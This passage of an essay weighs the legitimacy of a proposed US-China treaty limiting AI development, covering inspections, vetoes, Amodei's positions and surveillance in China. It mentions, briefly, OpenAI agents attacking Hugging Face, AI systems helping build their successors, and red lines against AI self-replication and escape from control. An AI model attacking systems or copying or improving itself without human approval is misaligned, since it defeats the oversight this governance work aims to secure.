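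The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which governs the treaty. They must agree on every new decision, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. They may invite other countries to join their discussions, and the council may grow. Bull would recognise this as management by the great powers. Scher and colleagues defend it on similar grounds, arguing that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly.

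Rawls allowed peoples to accept unequal roles in a joint organisation if they agreed to those roles as equals. But this council gives China a higher position than Japan or Kazanistan, even though Rawls would deny China equal standing. He could defend the arrangement only as a temporary expedient that the other peoples had freely accepted.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, the Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal criticise the habit of judging AI governance only by whether it prevents bad outcomes. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks properties it needs to be legitimate. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which they wrote with Tallberg and other colleagues, makes the related point that both the procedures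 and the outcomes of AI governance should meet ideals such as democracy and justice.

By that standard the council does badly. The United States and China contain about a fifth of the world's people, and most of them are Chinese citizens who cannot vote their rulers out. Everyone else would live under limits they had no share in setting. Kumari (2026) raises the same worry in *AI slow down* about any arrangement in which two powers set the pace. Stilz's conditions suggest requiring representatives of most of the world's peoples to approve the ceiling and any later change to it. The United States and China could each keep a veto over raising the ceiling, since each would want assurance that the other could not outvote it and resume the race.

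Erman and Furendal's standard is harder to apply if a treaty is urgent. If extinction is a serious possibility within a few years, a ban agreed by two governments may be the only one possible in time. Buchanan and Keohane's exception for cases with no feasible alternative would then apply, though the council would have to show that it was willing to admit other governments later.

Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the site of any medium-sized training run (one between the two thresholds), examine the code and data, and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspector may refuse. The clause requires them to check the training methods against an approved list, but it does not restrict their reasons for refusing.

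Inspectors could turn a rule about compute into a rule about what AI may say. Suppose a university in São Paulo wants to train a Portuguese language model on a century of newspapers, including reports of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The Chinese inspector could withhold approval until the university removed those reports. An American inspector might also make demands about content, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 not to buy "woke" AI models.

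All four positions give reason to reject this clause as it stands. Even a pluralist would object, because it lets two governments interfere in Brazil's universities for reasons unrelated to safety. Limiting refusals to a published list of technical dangers and requiring written reasons would be enough. Inspectors would still see the data but could not object to its political content.

The draft treaty denies AI chips to countries that do not join. It provides for sanctions against those that build dangerous systems anyway, and allows coalition members to disrupt such projects if sanctions fail. Nardin's objection to imposing one group's purposes on others is weaker here than usual, because a superintelligence built in a country outside the treaty would endanger the members too. Stilz would allow tariffs but no interference inside another state's territory, even if most of the world's peoples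 had approved the treaty.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the treaty has to cover it in some way. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the treaty without being a member, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But if Taiwan applied the clause on medium-sized runs as written, it would have to let officials from China, which threatens to annex it, inspect its computing centres. Cosmopolitans would reject this. A pluralist who gives weight to diplomatic recognition might not, but could still accept that inspectors from a third country would work just as well.

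### The case for letting democracies go first

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long argued that democracies should get ahead before they deal with China. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use its lead in AI to gain military superiority while blocking its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until even its opponents found it better to accept the same terms. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991". Under this plan, a one-party state could eventually join the arrangement but would not write its terms.

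The argument depends on how much power AI will bring. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a new country of ten million Nobel Prize winners, and said it would probably strengthen a state's armed forces and intelligence services as well as its economy. If he is right, a one-party state that built such AI first could dictate terms to everyone else. In a January 2026 essay, he supported using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, though he also wanted absolute bans on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda in democracies. In a June essay, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it, he still presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded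 democracies.

That September he changed his position in one important respect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI because systems were beginning to help build their successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators lasting access, like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
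3. Democratic governments "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

The third step leaves more room for co-authorship than the 2024 plan did, because it involves coordinating with a government rather than waiting for it to accept a bargain that others wrote. He added that the steps need not happen in order. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he opposed any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. In a sequel on 30 November, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.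 He suggested instead that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Negotiating from strength has some historical support. The Soviet Union agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles only after American ones had arrived in Europe. Anthropic argued in 2026 that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. And if democracies draft a text first, journalists and voters can criticise it before it reaches Beijing.

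But a lead gives other countries a reason to catch up. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke the same response. The first reactions from China fit that description. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, as calling Amodei's September proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it would be more effective to emphasise what both sides stand to lose, as the superpowers did in their arms talks.

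Amodei's company also stands to gain from keeping the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. This matters for co-authorship because, without a treaty, voters would not necessarily make the rules. Scher and colleagues warn that a private company will probably build superintelligence first, with perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Those people would also be unelected, and Chinese citizens have even less influence over an American company than over their own government.

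### The case for writing the rules together

The opposing view is that the United States and China must write the rules together because either can break them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A treaty that China ignored would therefore delay the danger by only months.

Scientists from both countries have argued for cooperation at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began near Oxford in 2023. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' list of participants, shows that Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed the last two. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines", including one that no AI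 system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

The scientists presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials were enthusiastic, though this is the organisers' account and being enthusiastic did not bind the officials to anything. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, said there that the leading AI countries had to collaborate to understand and reduce the risks.

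Chinese scholars have also argued for common rules outside these meetings. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons" to protect them. He wanted humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons and the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between China and the United States were making it harder to manage the risks of AI. Scholars in China cannot safely criticise the Party's own use of AI, so their silence about it is uninformative. Their warnings that AI might escape human control seem more informative, because they don't obviously flatter a government that wants to lead the field.

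The dialogues' proposals are also less intrusive than MIRI's. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a plan from 2024 under which developers would show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, so no Chinese official would approve a training run in Brazil. An international body would coordinate standards, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. But each government would have to trust the other's regulators, and a one-party state's regulators answer to the same Party that might want to cheat.

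Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting even more modestly, with technical experts regularly exchanging information but not bargaining. Red lines might follow once the two sides had restored some trust. This approach suits the rule on incident warnings, but it is a poor fit for the halt if the danger is as close as Amodei fears, because trust could take longer to build than the technology. The two sides may have less to overcome than their rivalry suggests, since GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that the major powers are beginning to agree, though only about catastrophic dangers.

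Other states have good reason to include China in drafting a treaty on AI, because China has the power to wreck it. That power does not give China's rulers a right to take part, or mean that they represent Chinese citizens when they sign. If it did, a government could gain moral standing by becoming more dangerous. A jointly written limit on AI development would have to get its legitimacy from the harm it prevents, the continuing consent of democracies, and some way for other peoples to be heard. A one-party state can help write a rule that is legitimate for those reasons, even though Rawls would still deny that its rulers took part as equals in good standing.

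### Whether a joint treaty would entrench one-party rule

A deeper objection is that AI helps one-party states stay in power, so a treaty that made China a partner in governing AI might make its system permanent. The best-known evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and compared these with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought significantly more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest.

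The four economists used the weather to test whether the technology worked, because weather affects how likely people are to protest and the police cannot control it. Weather that usually encourages protest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. Companies that won a police contract also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software products in the following two years.

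This is fairly good evidence that the purchases reduced unrest, but only the weather varied randomly. The places that bought more cameras may also have hired more police or censored more local news, which would make unrest look rarer in a database built from news reports. The study allowed for some other differences, such as wealth. Surveillance does not prevent every protest. In November 2022, people in several heavily monitored Chinese cities protested openly against pandemic lockdowns, although the police used phone records and cameras to trace some protesters.

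Newer evidence suggests that the uses are spreading. In a later study, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned an account apparently linked to the Chinese government. The user wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. The request shows what some officials want but not whether such tracking works. The political scientist Eddie Yang has found that such tools are limited because people who fear punishment censor themselves, which leaves the government with worse data for training its AI.

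A compute ceiling would do little to take these tools away. Training a standard facial recognition network takes roughly 70 billion operations per photograph. Going through 42 million photographs 20 times would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires permission. The draft also lets countries keep using their existing AI models, some of which are good enough to search private messages for critics.

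Unlimited development could be much worse for Chinese dissidents, however. Rulers need soldiers, police and censors, who sometimes refuse orders. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. Other officers led his army in, but a government that expects refusals has to be more careful about what it orders. On Wiens's theory, rulers govern better when they need the cooperation of people who can withhold it. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need, in a democracy as well as in China. A ceiling on AI development that prevented such systems would protect people from their own governments, whatever the governments' reasons for signing it.

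Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but think that uncontrolled development carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, transparent and under multilateral control. Their proposal is more reassuring about the United States, the source of their examples of existing powers, than about China, where no independent court could enforce these limits. The Party can already watch its researchers closely, so the treaty might add little to its powers at home, but it could add more abroad. If a Chinese AI scientist who had criticised the Party fled to Canada and joined a laboratory there, Beijing might accuse her of forbidden research and demand to question her, or ask Canada to send her back.

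A democracy could sign an agreement setting the ceiling and still refuse to cooperate with such requests. The agreement should let only the country where a researcher lives question her, rule out any duty to return her, and leave every member free to criticise how the others treat their people. China might object to the last provision, but accepting all three would not weaken its assurance that other countries are keeping to the ceiling. If it refused to sign because of them, it would be asking for something other than safety.
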